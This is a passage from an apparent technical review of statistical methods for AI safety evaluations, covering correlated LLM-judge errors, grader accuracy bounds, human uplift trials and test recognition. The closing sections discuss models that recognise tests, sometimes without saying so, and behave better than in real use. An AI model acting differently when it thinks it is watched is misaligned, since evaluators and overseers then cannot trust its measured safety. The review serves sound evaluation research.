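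The extreme case is implausible, but shared errors are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) asked judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They convert the average correlation ρ between judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found stronger correlation among more accurate models, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated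 errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

If graders erred independently, three would be enough to find the true rate θ without any human labels. Two graders would then agree beyond chance only because their verdicts both depend on the true label. If J₁, J₂ and J₃ are the graders' J values, the covariance between graders 1 and 2 would be θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂, with matching formulas for the other pairs. The corresponding three-way term would be θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃. These four equations have four unknowns, θ and the three J values.

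Ameur and colleagues relax the independence assumption using a sensitivity parameter, Γ (unrelated to Rosenbaum's Γ). They let each of the four observed quantities differ from its value under independence by at most Γ, and keep every θ that remains possible. In their simulated example, the true rate is 52.5% and the independence formula gives 50.2%. When Γ matches the dependence they built into the simulation, the range is 41.3% to 59.7%. With half that Γ, it is 45.7% to 54.7%.

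The three graders' votes cannot determine Γ, because agreement caused by a shared error looks the same as agreement caused by a real violation. Ameur and colleagues accept three outside sources for Γ: human labels, experiments on separate data, or a range fixed in advance. If none of these is available, they recommend showing how the answer changes with Γ and not certifying any ranking.

### Bounds from a minimum accuracy

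*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* gets useful limits by assuming a minimum accuracy for the grader instead of exact error rates. Suppose the grader catches at least a share a of violations and correctly passes at least a share b of harmless outputs. The flagged share w is then at least θa, since real violations alone produce that many flags. It is at most θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b), which is its value if the grader catches every violation and raises as many false alarms as b allows. Rearranging both gives

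(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a,

with the limits cut off at 0% and 100%. For a single grader's yes-or-no flags, this is the whole identified set.

Suppose a = 0.7, b = 0.98 and the danger threshold is 2% (invented numbers). If the grader flags 2% of outputs, the true share of violations is between 0 and 2.9%, because the flags could all be false alarms, or they could all be real with another 30% of violations missed. If it flags 5%, the true share is between 3.1% and 7.1%, so the whole range is above the threshold. To support a reassuring claim with this grader, the flagged share has to be below 1.4%. For a given flagged share, the upper limit depends only on a, so an evaluator who wants to support a reassuring claim should use human labels to measure how many violations the grader misses.

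The paper applies the bounds to 1,000 responses that experts had already labelled, of which 65% were toxic. The graders were three older models.

| Information used | Bounds on the toxic share |
|---|---|
| Claude-2's flags | 15.6% to 78.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's flags | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| GPT-4's flags | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| All three graders' flags, by name | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| Number of flags per response only | 34.8% to 73.1% |
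| All three by name, with sampling error in the graders' accuracy | 46.8% to 74.4% |

The two weaker graders added nothing to GPT-4. Keeping only the count of how many graders flagged each response nearly doubled the width of the range, because a flag from Claude-2, which caught 34.5% of toxic responses, then counted as much as one from GPT-4, which caught 79.5%. The dataset contained only these counts for another 28,194 responses, and the range for those was 55.4% to 100%. Evaluators should therefore keep each grader's answer, not just the total.

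In these data, the three graders also tended to make errors on the same responses. All three missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses and wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the harmless ones. Based on each grader's error rates, those shares would have been about 4.5% and 0.3% if their errors had been independent.

The bounds are valid here because the minimum accuracies came from the same responses. For a new model, a and b must hold on that model's outputs. If the grader in the long-run example had a stated minimum of 70% but caught only 40% of cheating, the upper limit would be 1.7%, below the true rate of 3%. An evaluator can choose a lower a to be safe, but only human labels from the target runs can show whether it is low enough.

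### Certifying a model with an imperfect judge

A regulator may want a yes-or-no answer with a known chance of error. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test that certifies a model only if its violation rate is convincingly below a threshold α. At exactly that rate, the judge would flag a share α′ = (1 − TNR) + Jα of outputs. Certification requires the observed share to fall below α′ by a margin. For a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model at the threshold, the margin is

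1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/n₀],

where the judge labels n outputs, and people label n₁ violations and n₀ harmless outputs to estimate its error rates.

Suppose α is 2%, the judge has a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 98%, and n, n₁ and n₀ are 10,000, 50 and 450 (again invented). Then α′ is 3.6%, but the margin lowers the cut-off to 2.4%. A model with no violations would have 2% of its outputs flagged, so a model passes only if its corrected rate is below about 0.6%. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, a corrected rate of up to 1.6% would pass. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap". In this example, nearly all of it comes from having only 450 harmless outputs with human labels, and grading another million outputs automatically would barely reduce it.

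When violations are rare, using the judge may be worse than relying on the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test is more likely to certify a safe model than a test that uses only the human labels. The judge above does not meet this condition for a model with a true violation rate of 1% and a threshold of 2%. Even a judge that caught 90% of violations would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.45% to meet it. Their own simulations used a much easier threshold of 25%, and they warn that the test's approximations become less accurate for rare failures and very small calibration sets.

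Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference was often better at certifying safe models. This method starts from the average human label and uses the judge's labels to make that estimate more precise, giving less weight to a judge that predicts human labels poorly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared it with direct corrections in simulations where the judge was substantially biased. Intervals based on the judge's raw labels never contained the true value, while those from prediction-powered inference contained it close to as often as stated. The paper leaves shifts between calibration and test outputs to future work, and Feng and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same.

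### Judges, prompts and policy wording

A judge's error rates are specific to its set-up, and even changes that should make no difference can alter its verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges the same agent transcripts with reworded versions of a safety policy, after three people agreed that each rewording kept the meaning. They also repeated the original prompt to measure how often verdicts changed without any rewording, which ranged from 0.7% to 6.8% among the four small judges they tested. Moving an exception from the middle of the policy to the front changed a further 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. Averaged over all the equivalent rewordings, the increase over repeating the original prompt was between 1.1% and 7.6%.

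The judges responded to real changes in the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards unsafe. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol changed no more verdicts after an equivalent rewording than when it repeated the same evaluation. Weng and colleagues classify 31% of its changes as unreasonable because they occurred on clear cases, but ordinary variation between repeats could explain those.

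If 9% of individual verdicts change, the violation rate moves by less than 9 points because some of the changes cancel out. But a net shift of even one point would matter a great deal to a claim that the violation rate is below 1%. Evaluators can check for such a shift by grading the same transcripts under several equivalent versions of the policy.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared the sources of variation in judges' grades. Three judges graded 141 responses to hazardous prompts, eight times for each combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures (settings for how random the judge's output is). Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while prompt wording and temperature accounted for less than 5% each. The figure for prompt wording is a lower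 bound. The judges called 94% of the responses safe, so these shares could differ in a test with more violations.

Messing's safety test had no human labels, so its target value was the judges' average. A standard 95% interval that ignored choices such as which judge and prompt to use contained that value only 80% of the time. Doubling the number of responses would cut the variance by about 39%, while relying on one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance. Using three judges and three prompts would halve the standard error at nine times the cost, and spending beyond that would achieve little. Adding judges makes their average more stable but does not remove any error they share.

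### A random audit or wider bounds?

People can label a random sample of the target runs themselves, which avoids having to assume that error rates carry over from elsewhere. Ameur and colleagues combine such an audit with the judge's labels. A statistical model first predicts each run's outcome, mᵢ, from the judge's verdict and features such as length. People then label run i with a known probability φᵢ, and the estimate is the average over all runs of

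mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ),

where Rᵢ is 1 if people labelled the run and 0 if they did not, and Yᵢ is their label. A run with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times when selected, so on average the second term cancels the prediction errors, however bad the predictions are. The prediction for a run must not use that run's own human label.

Ameur and colleagues tested this on four agents in a partly simulated benchmark, where they knew the true success rates. The Rogan–Gladen correction used the judge's exact average error rates from the calibration runs, so those rates had no sampling error. Its largest bias was still 24.5 points, its 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time, and it never recovered the correct ranking in 250 repetitions. Random audits kept the largest bias below 0.3 points, and their intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time. Ameur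 and colleagues acknowledge that real agents and live judges could behave differently, but random selection would still keep the audit unbiased.

Estimating error rates separately for each kind of run is an alternative, but it needs many labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 groups by length, task and tool use, 600 calibration labels covered only 21% of the target runs adequately, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 7.7 points. A random audit of 12% of the target runs had an average error of about 2 points.

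For rare violations, the evaluator can concentrate the audit on the runs the grader flagged, as long as the other runs have a known chance of being selected. Suppose a grader flags 200 of 10,000 runs. People check all 200 and confirm 120 violations, then check a random 500 of the 9,800 unflagged runs. If they find no violations there, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the number of missed violations is about 59, so the overall rate is between 1.2% and 1.8%. The bounds with a = 0.7 and b = 0.98 gave 0 to 2.9% for the same flagged share. If the 500 runs contained a single violation, the upper limit on the overall rate would rise to about 2.1%, just over the threshold. These numbers are invented, but any such audit depends heavily on the few violations people find among unflagged runs.

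Ruling out lower rates requires much larger audits. To rule out a rate of 2% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 150 randomly chosen runs with no violations, and to rule out 0.1%, about 3,000. Stopping as soon as the interval looks good enough invalidates an ordinary interval. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated 95% intervals after every run, up to 3,000 runs, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of sequences. A wider interval designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%.

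An evaluator who has the transcripts and can pay for a few hundred labels should usually prefer the audit, which Ameur and colleagues recommend as the default. Outside readers who see only a published flagged share have to use the bounds.

The audit also assumes that people label correctly. In the toxicity data, individual human annotators caught 79% to 86% of the responses that experts judged toxic, and correctly labeled 80% to 93% of the rest as non-toxic. GPT-4 was about as accurate, at 79.5% and 87.1%. A single hurried reader may therefore be no better than the grader under audit, and may be worse at spotting cheating that an agent has hidden in a long transcript. If the evaluator cannot have experts review each sampled run, the same bounds apply to the human labels, with a and b describing the human reviewers instead of the grader.

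## How robust are human uplift trials to dropout and selective participation?

A human uplift trial gives some people access to an AI model and compares their results with those of people without it. Random assignment removes confounding at the start, but later events can still bias the comparison. People may drop out of the two groups for different reasons, and some of those without access may use AI anyway. Selection can also happen before assignment, when people decide whether to join and which tasks to bring. The comparison is then still fair, but it covers only the people and tasks that entered the trial.

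### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest public trial of its kind, run between June and August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had involved ten people or fewer, or had covered only short tasks.

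The main outcome was completing a core workflow of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it, as did five of the 76 without. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Even if every assumption behind the trial holds, sampling error leaves open the possibility that AI more than doubles a novice's chance of success.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative, but they chose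 the analysis after the trial, and it assumes that results on one task help predict results on another. The ratio is also hard to compare across tasks because its maximum varies. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so the ratio there could not exceed 1.8, whereas for the core workflow it could reach 15.

Dropout matters less to the main result than sampling error does. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 of them in the AI group, and none completed the workflow. Suppose the danger threshold is a risk ratio of 2 (an invented figure). Even with no extra successes in the internet group, at least 7 of those 13 would have had to finish, had they stayed, to reach it. Only 4 of the 64 who stayed in the AI group finished, so this is very unlikely.

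### Treating the dropouts' results as unknown

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where participants had to keep human cells alive and growing. With AI, 53 of 77 people (69%) succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 (55%) without it. The difference is 13.6 percentage points (95% interval: −1.8 to +28.1).

Hong and colleagues counted participants who dropped out without succeeding as failures. This makes sense if the estimand is what happens when novices get access to AI, because someone who gives up has failed. It is less suitable for estimating what novices could achieve if they persisted, as a determined attacker might, because nobody knows how those who dropped out would have done.

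The published counts are enough for a recalculation. Of the people who attended nearly all sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without. Two further people in each group succeeded despite poor attendance. That leaves 11 failures in the AI group and 10 in the internet group among people who did not attend fully. Treating those 21 outcomes as unknown gives these worst-case bounds:

lowest difference = 53/77 − 52/76 = +0.4 points

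highest difference = 64/77 − 42/76 = +27.9 points.

The estimated effect stays positive, but only barely, and only if sampling error is ignored. Including sampling error widens the range to roughly −14 to +42 points.

A developer's claim that uplift is small depends on the upper end of the range. With an illustrative danger threshold of 20 points, the breakdown value is five successes among the 11 people who left the AI group, assuming none among the 10 who left the internet group. Five successes is quite plausible, since 80% of those who stayed in the AI group succeeded, but the assumption of none in the internet group is much less plausible, since 63% of those who stayed in it succeeded. A trial could narrow the range by recording why people leave, or by paying them to return for a final assessment.

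### When people do not follow their assignment

Hong and colleagues used an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares participants according to the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. This preserves the benefit of randomisation, but it measures the effect of being given access, which can differ from the effect of use.

Four of the 76 people in the internet group reported that they had occasionally used forbidden AI tools. If AI helps, such use raises the internet group's success rate and makes the model look safer. The possible effect on the cell culture result is limited. If all four succeeded only because of AI, the internet group would have had 38 successes without it, and the difference between the groups would have been 18.8 percentage points instead of 13.6.

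The same four people could matter far more for the core workflow. If they were among the five who completed it, and would have failed without AI, the risk ratio would be 3.9 instead of 0.79. Hong and colleagues found that leaving the four out did not change any conclusion. That does not rule out this extreme case, because the difference between 4 successes out of 77 and 1 out of 72 is not statistically significant either. Publishing how many of the four completed the workflow would show whether this case is possible.

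Leaving people out because of what they did after assignment can also make the groups less comparable. A standard alternative estimates the effect on compliers, meaning people who use AI if and only if they are assigned to it. It assumes that assignment affects success only through use, and that nobody would use AI only when forbidden to. Under these assumptions, the effect on compliers is the intention-to-treat difference divided by the difference in use between the groups. Two people in the AI group left without opening the tools, so use was 75/77 in that group and 4/76 in the other, a difference of 92 percentage points. Dividing by this difference raises the estimate for cell culture from 13.6 to 14.7 points.

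For the effect on all participants, the same assumptions give only bounds. Nobody observed how people who use AI regardless of the rules would do without it, or how the two who never opened the tools would have done with them. Allowing any outcome for both groups puts the average effect between about 8 and 21 points, before sampling error. (These are recalculations, and they treat occasional use as full use.)

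Differences in how people used the models are harder to correct for. Some people in the AI group hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues report that heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But the odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a strong link. People also chose how much to use the models, so if those who were struggling asked more questions, comparing heavier and lighter users would understate the benefit.

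### Lee bounds

Worst-case bounds are wide because they allow any pattern of dropout. In 2009, the economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds that require an extra assumption, called monotonicity, that treatment assignment affects dropout in only one direction. If the treatment makes some people leave, it must not cause anyone to stay who would otherwise have left.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) used Lee bounds in a Microsoft experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The experiment was not a safety evaluation, but dropout was severe and differed between the groups. In one task, pairs of employees wrote a plan with Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the pairs could work as they liked, while the other half, the structured group, had to discuss the plan on a call and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Each group had 97 pairs,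 of which 93 submitted a plan in the unstructured group and only 71 in the structured group. An automated grader scored the structured group's plans 4.96 points lower on a 22-point scale.

The pairs that failed to submit might have been the weakest ones, in which case the true harm from the structured method would be larger, or the strongest. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The unstructured group has 22 more plans than the structured group. Under monotonicity, these 22 came from pairs that would not have submitted under the structured method.
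2. Nobody knows which plans they are, so the analyst removes the 22 lowest-scoring plans from the unstructured group and compares the averages. This gives a difference of −7.01.
3. The analyst then puts them back and removes the 22 highest-scoring plans instead. The difference is −3.34.

Ignoring sampling error, the true effect lies between the two values for pairs that would have submitted a plan under either method. The conclusion that the structured method lowered scores still holds, even after Farach and colleagues allow for sampling error.

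A second result is not robust to missing submissions. In a later task, employees worked alone after training that presented Copilot either as a "thought partner" or as an ordinary tool. Among those who submitted a document, 67 of 87 in the first group got a perfect score, compared with 76 of 123 in the second, a difference of 15 points. Each group began with 194 people. Removing 36 documents from the second group to match the first group's 87 gives a range from −10 to +31 points, so the "thought partner" training could have helped or harmed. Recalculating for all 388 people without assuming monotonicity gives a range from −41 to +51 points.

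The Lee bounds depend heavily on monotonicity, which the data cannot confirm. It is plausible for the first task, since arranging a call is an extra obstacle. It is more doubtful for the second, because the training might have encouraged some people to finish and put others off. The experiment also held all the ordinary sessions in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, so some people may have been free to finish only in the morning or only in the afternoon. Lee bounds also do not correct for any effect of the time of day on the quality of the work.

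Lee bounds are subject to sampling error, like any other bounds. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb et al., 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot about one conspiracy theory made people less inclined to believe others a month later. People who had talked to it were slightly more likely to return for the follow-up. The Lee bounds ran from −5.7 to −1.1 points on a 100-point scale of belief, which suggests a real reduction, but the confidence interval around them ran from −9.7 to +3.0.

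Dropout in the laboratory trial was nearly equal across arms, so the Lee bounds for cell culture are very narrow. The table compares four analyses of the same data.

| Treatment of people who did not attend fully | Effect of AI on cell-culture success | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures unless they succeeded | +13.6 points | Hong and colleagues |
| Leave them out | +17.2 points | Hong and colleagues |
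| Leave them out and apply Lee bounds | +16.4 to +17.7 points | Recalculation |
| Treat their failures as unknown | +0.4 to +27.9 points | Recalculation |

The Lee bounds are narrow because they assume monotonicity, which, when dropout is nearly equal, implies that almost the same people would have stayed in either group. But AI might have kept some novices from giving up while frustrating others into leaving. The two groups would then have lost similar numbers of different people, and the effect could lie well outside the range of 16 to 18 points.

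### Developers who keep tasks out of the experiment

How much AI speeds up programmers matters for safety because faster programming could speed up the development of more capable AI. In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. METR began a second trial that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the second trial's results.

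The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI changed the time per task by −18% (−38% to +9%). For the 47 new developers, the estimate is −4% (−15% to +9%). But between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50.

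The comparison is still fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but those are probably the tasks on which AI helps least. A mixture calculation shows how much the withheld tasks could matter. Suppose they made up 30% of the work, measured by the time it would take without AI, and the rest showed the −4% of the new developers. For the overall change to be −20%, the change x on the withheld tasks has to satisfy

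0.7 × (−4%) + 0.3 × x = −20%, so x ≈ −57%.

The 30% is an assumption. The answer depends heavily on the share of tasks that developers withheld, which the survey did not measure. It measured the share of developers who withheld tasks.

| Share of work withheld | Change in time needed on withheld work |
|---|---|
| 10% | Impossible |
| 20% | −84% |
| 30% | −57% |
| 50% | −36% |

If developers withheld less than a sixth of the work, the overall change in time could not reach −20% even if AI did all the withheld tasks instantly. Sampling error also matters. With 30% withheld, the change needed on the withheld tasks is −32% if the true change on the submitted tasks was −15%, and −88% if it was +9%. Averaging the logarithms of the times, which is common for such data, gives a required change of −48% instead of −57%.

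The submitted tasks give some idea of whether −57% is plausible. TFD, a pseudonymous blogger, reanalysed the experiment in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and found a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer with the largest estimated speed-up gained 25%. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the highest estimates in the sample, TFD estimates an overall speed-up of about 20%. As TFD acknowledges, this cannot correct for the selection, because nobody has data on the missing tasks. Developers withheld those tasks because they expected AI to make an unusually large difference.

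Selection may have affected the first trial as well. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The early slowdown may therefore have been measured on tasks that were unusually unfavourable to AI.

Some developers in the second trial also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Because this dropout happened after assignment, it undermines the comparison between tasks done with and without AI. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the measured average time without AI is too short, and AI looks less useful than it is. METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the speed-up, so the estimate gives little support to a claim that AI has little effect.

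One solution is to give every participant the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not withhold tasks and did not have to work without AI. However, this design measures the difference between two models, not the uplift from having AI at all.

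Other estimates don't use random assignment. In July 2026, METR published an argument by Thomas Kwa that coding agents probably more than double the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Using this figure avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without AI, but the estimate depends on economic assumptions about how code output relates to research progress.

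### A threshold fixed in advance

The danger thresholds in the calculations above are invented. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set a threshold before running a large study for Amazon. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Non-experts wrote attack plans on paper, and experts scored them without knowing which plans AI had helped with.

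The study had three groups. One planned with AI from the start, another planned without it, and a crossover group planned without AI on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. Comparing the AI group's plans with the other two groups' first-day plans gives "generative" uplift, the help a model provides in making a plan from scratch. Comparing the crossover group's plans before and after revision gives "revisionist" uplift, the help a model provides in improving an existing plan.

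Uplift counts as material if, on at least one measure, both comparisons show a statistically significant increase of at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this criterion. Amazon then added safety training and updated its content filters, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

A sensitivity analysis can show how high the missing scores would have to be for the average uplift to reach a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 45 of the 50 people assigned to the AI group hand in usable plans that score an average of 6 points above the control group (invented numbers). The other five would have had to average 46 points above the control group to reach the threshold. This calculation requires the number of people originally assigned to each group. Gupta and colleagues give group sizes for usable plans, which range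 from 35 to 49. The smallest group was the one that planned radiological attacks with AI from the start, so dropout there would be worth checking.

The crossover group had both AI and a second day, and no group had a second day without AI, so some of the improvement in its revised plans may come from the extra time. A sensitivity parameter could represent the gain from time alone. If revised plans scored 14 points higher, for instance, and more than 4 of those points came from the extra day, the uplift from AI would fall below the 10-point threshold. A control group that revised its plans without AI would remove the problem.

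The rule is better suited to confirming uplift than to ruling it out. A domain can fail to meet the rule because the model gives little help or because the sample was too small to show a statistically significant effect. Correcting for the number of measures, as Gupta and colleagues do, reduces false alarms but makes real uplift harder to detect. Requiring both kinds of uplift has the same two effects, although an attacker would need only one kind.

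### From student volunteers to current models and real attackers

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. Their participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, which are now well behind the best available. We can express the problem as how much more helpful current models would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Suppose the danger threshold (also invented) is a risk ratio of 3 on a typical laboratory task. To reach it, newer models would have to multiply the pooled estimate of 1.42 by 2.1, or the upper limit of 2.62 by only 1.15.

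There is no reliable way to convert progress on other tasks into that multiplier. The 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot is for programming, and the laboratory trial found that people struggled to turn models' advice into practical skill. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Still, a multiplier of 1.15 is a small margin for more than a year of progress, so the trial gives little reassurance about current models.

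Real attackers would also differ from the volunteers in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. The volunteers had an equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials, but they could work on the tasks only four hours a day, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. They also had to be available for 39 sessions and accept random assignment, which may have excluded people unwilling to work without AI, as in the developer trial.

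Researchers could reweight the volunteers to resemble the people they worry about if they knew which traits change the effect of AI, but the trial provides little evidence on this. Hong and colleagues found no significant evidence that the benefit in cell culture depended on biology experience or reasoning ability, but the intervals are wide. Each additional standard deviation of biology experience could multiply the odds ratio for AI's effect by anything from 0.34 to 1.36. Nearly all of the volunteers were novices, so even a precise estimate would be weak evidence about someone with years of laboratory training.

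## What if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test?

Volunteers in an uplift trial know they are in one, but evaluators usually try to keep a model from knowing it is being tested, because it may behave better than it would in real use. Models increasingly recognise tests anyway. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report published with the model), the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use.

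In a behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026), Anthropic had an automated investigator examine the model's internal activity in each transcript, and a judge then scored the findings (cheema, 2026). In 43% of transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The share was lower for its recent predecessors, at 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Even without such an estimate, an evaluator can calculate how large the effect would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

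### A parameter for the recognised runs

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 10,000 times and wants to claim that it will break its rules in fewer than 1% of real tasks (the numbers are invented). The agent recognised the test in 4,000 runs and committed no violations in them. It committed 30 violations in the other 6,000, so the raw rate across all runs is 0.3%.

The recognised runs show only how the agent behaves when it thinks someone is testing it. The evaluator needs to know how often it would have broken the rules on those same 4,000 tasks if it had thought they were real. Let λ be that unknown rate divided by the rate in the unrecognised runs, which is 0.5%. (This λ is unrelated to the ones used for matched pairs and leaked questions.) Then

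deployment rate = 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × λ × 0.5%.

Reporting the raw 0.3% amounts to assuming that λ is zero, meaning the agent would have committed no violations on the 4,000 tasks it recognised as tests even if it had believed they were real. If λ is 1, the deployment rate is 0.5%. The rate reaches 1% when λ is 3.5, in which case the recognised tasks would have produced 70 violations, a rate of 1.75%.

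Allowing for sampling error lowers this breakdown value to about 2.2. With 30 observed violations, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 40.7, which raises the violation rate on unrecognised tasks to 0.68%. If the evaluator sets no limit on λ, all 4,000 recognised tasks might have ended in violations, and the upper bound on the overall violation rate is about 40%. This is the worst-case bound for missing outcomes, applied to recognised runs instead of crashed ones.

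λ could easily be above 1. A scenario that leaves a password lying around is more tempting than routine work, and it also looks more like a test, so the agent may have recognised the most dangerous tasks. It could also be below 1, because an exam-style coding question is easy to recognise but offers few opportunities to do harm. An evaluator can get some idea by asking reviewers to rate how tempting each task is without telling them which ones the agent recognised.

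The breakdown value also depends on how many runs the agent recognised. The table keeps the 10,000 runs and the unrecognised rate of 0.5%.

| Share of runs recognised | Breakdown value of λ | Breakdown value with the 95% limit | Upper bound with no limit on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6.6 | 10.5% |
| 40% | 3.5 | 2.2 | 40.3% |
| 80% | 2.25 | 1.2 | 80.1% |

A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that readers should interpret an absence of observed failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. A breakdown value for λ is one way to do that with numbers.

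### Silent recognition and suspicion in real use

The formula assumes that the evaluator has correctly labelled which runs the agent recognised as tests. The usual method is to search the agent's reasoning and output for mentions of a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. OpenAI has a similar worry that metagaming, its term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario, may not remain legible in a model's written chain of thought.

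Silent recognition could matter a great deal in the invented case. If the agent silently recognised 2,000 of the 6,000 runs counted as unrecognised, and behaved well in all of them, the 30 violations came from only 4,000 runs. The violation rate in unrecognised runs is then 0.75%, and the breakdown value of λ falls from 3.5 to about 1.6. If the agent silently recognised 3,000, the rate is 1% and the claim fails even with λ at 1. If the 95% limit replaces the observed count of 30 violations, about 1,900 silently recognised runs are enough to make the claim fail at that λ.

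The formula also assumes that deployment tasks resemble the test tasks and that the agent would take all of them to be real. The second assumption may be too pessimistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as a fake-looking reply from a tool. A task that makes a model suspicious in a test would probably do so in deployment too, in which case the model's behaviour in the test is a reasonable guide to its behaviour in deployment. If half of the 4,000 recognised tasks would arouse the same suspicion in deployment, and the agent would again behave well, the breakdown value of λ for the remaining half doubles to 7.

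Models sometimes mistake real use for a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked copies of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of that model's conversations. The copies labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as evaluations. Most of those seemed to come from users trying out the model's abilities or wanting help with schoolwork.

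### Suspicion can make behaviour better or worse

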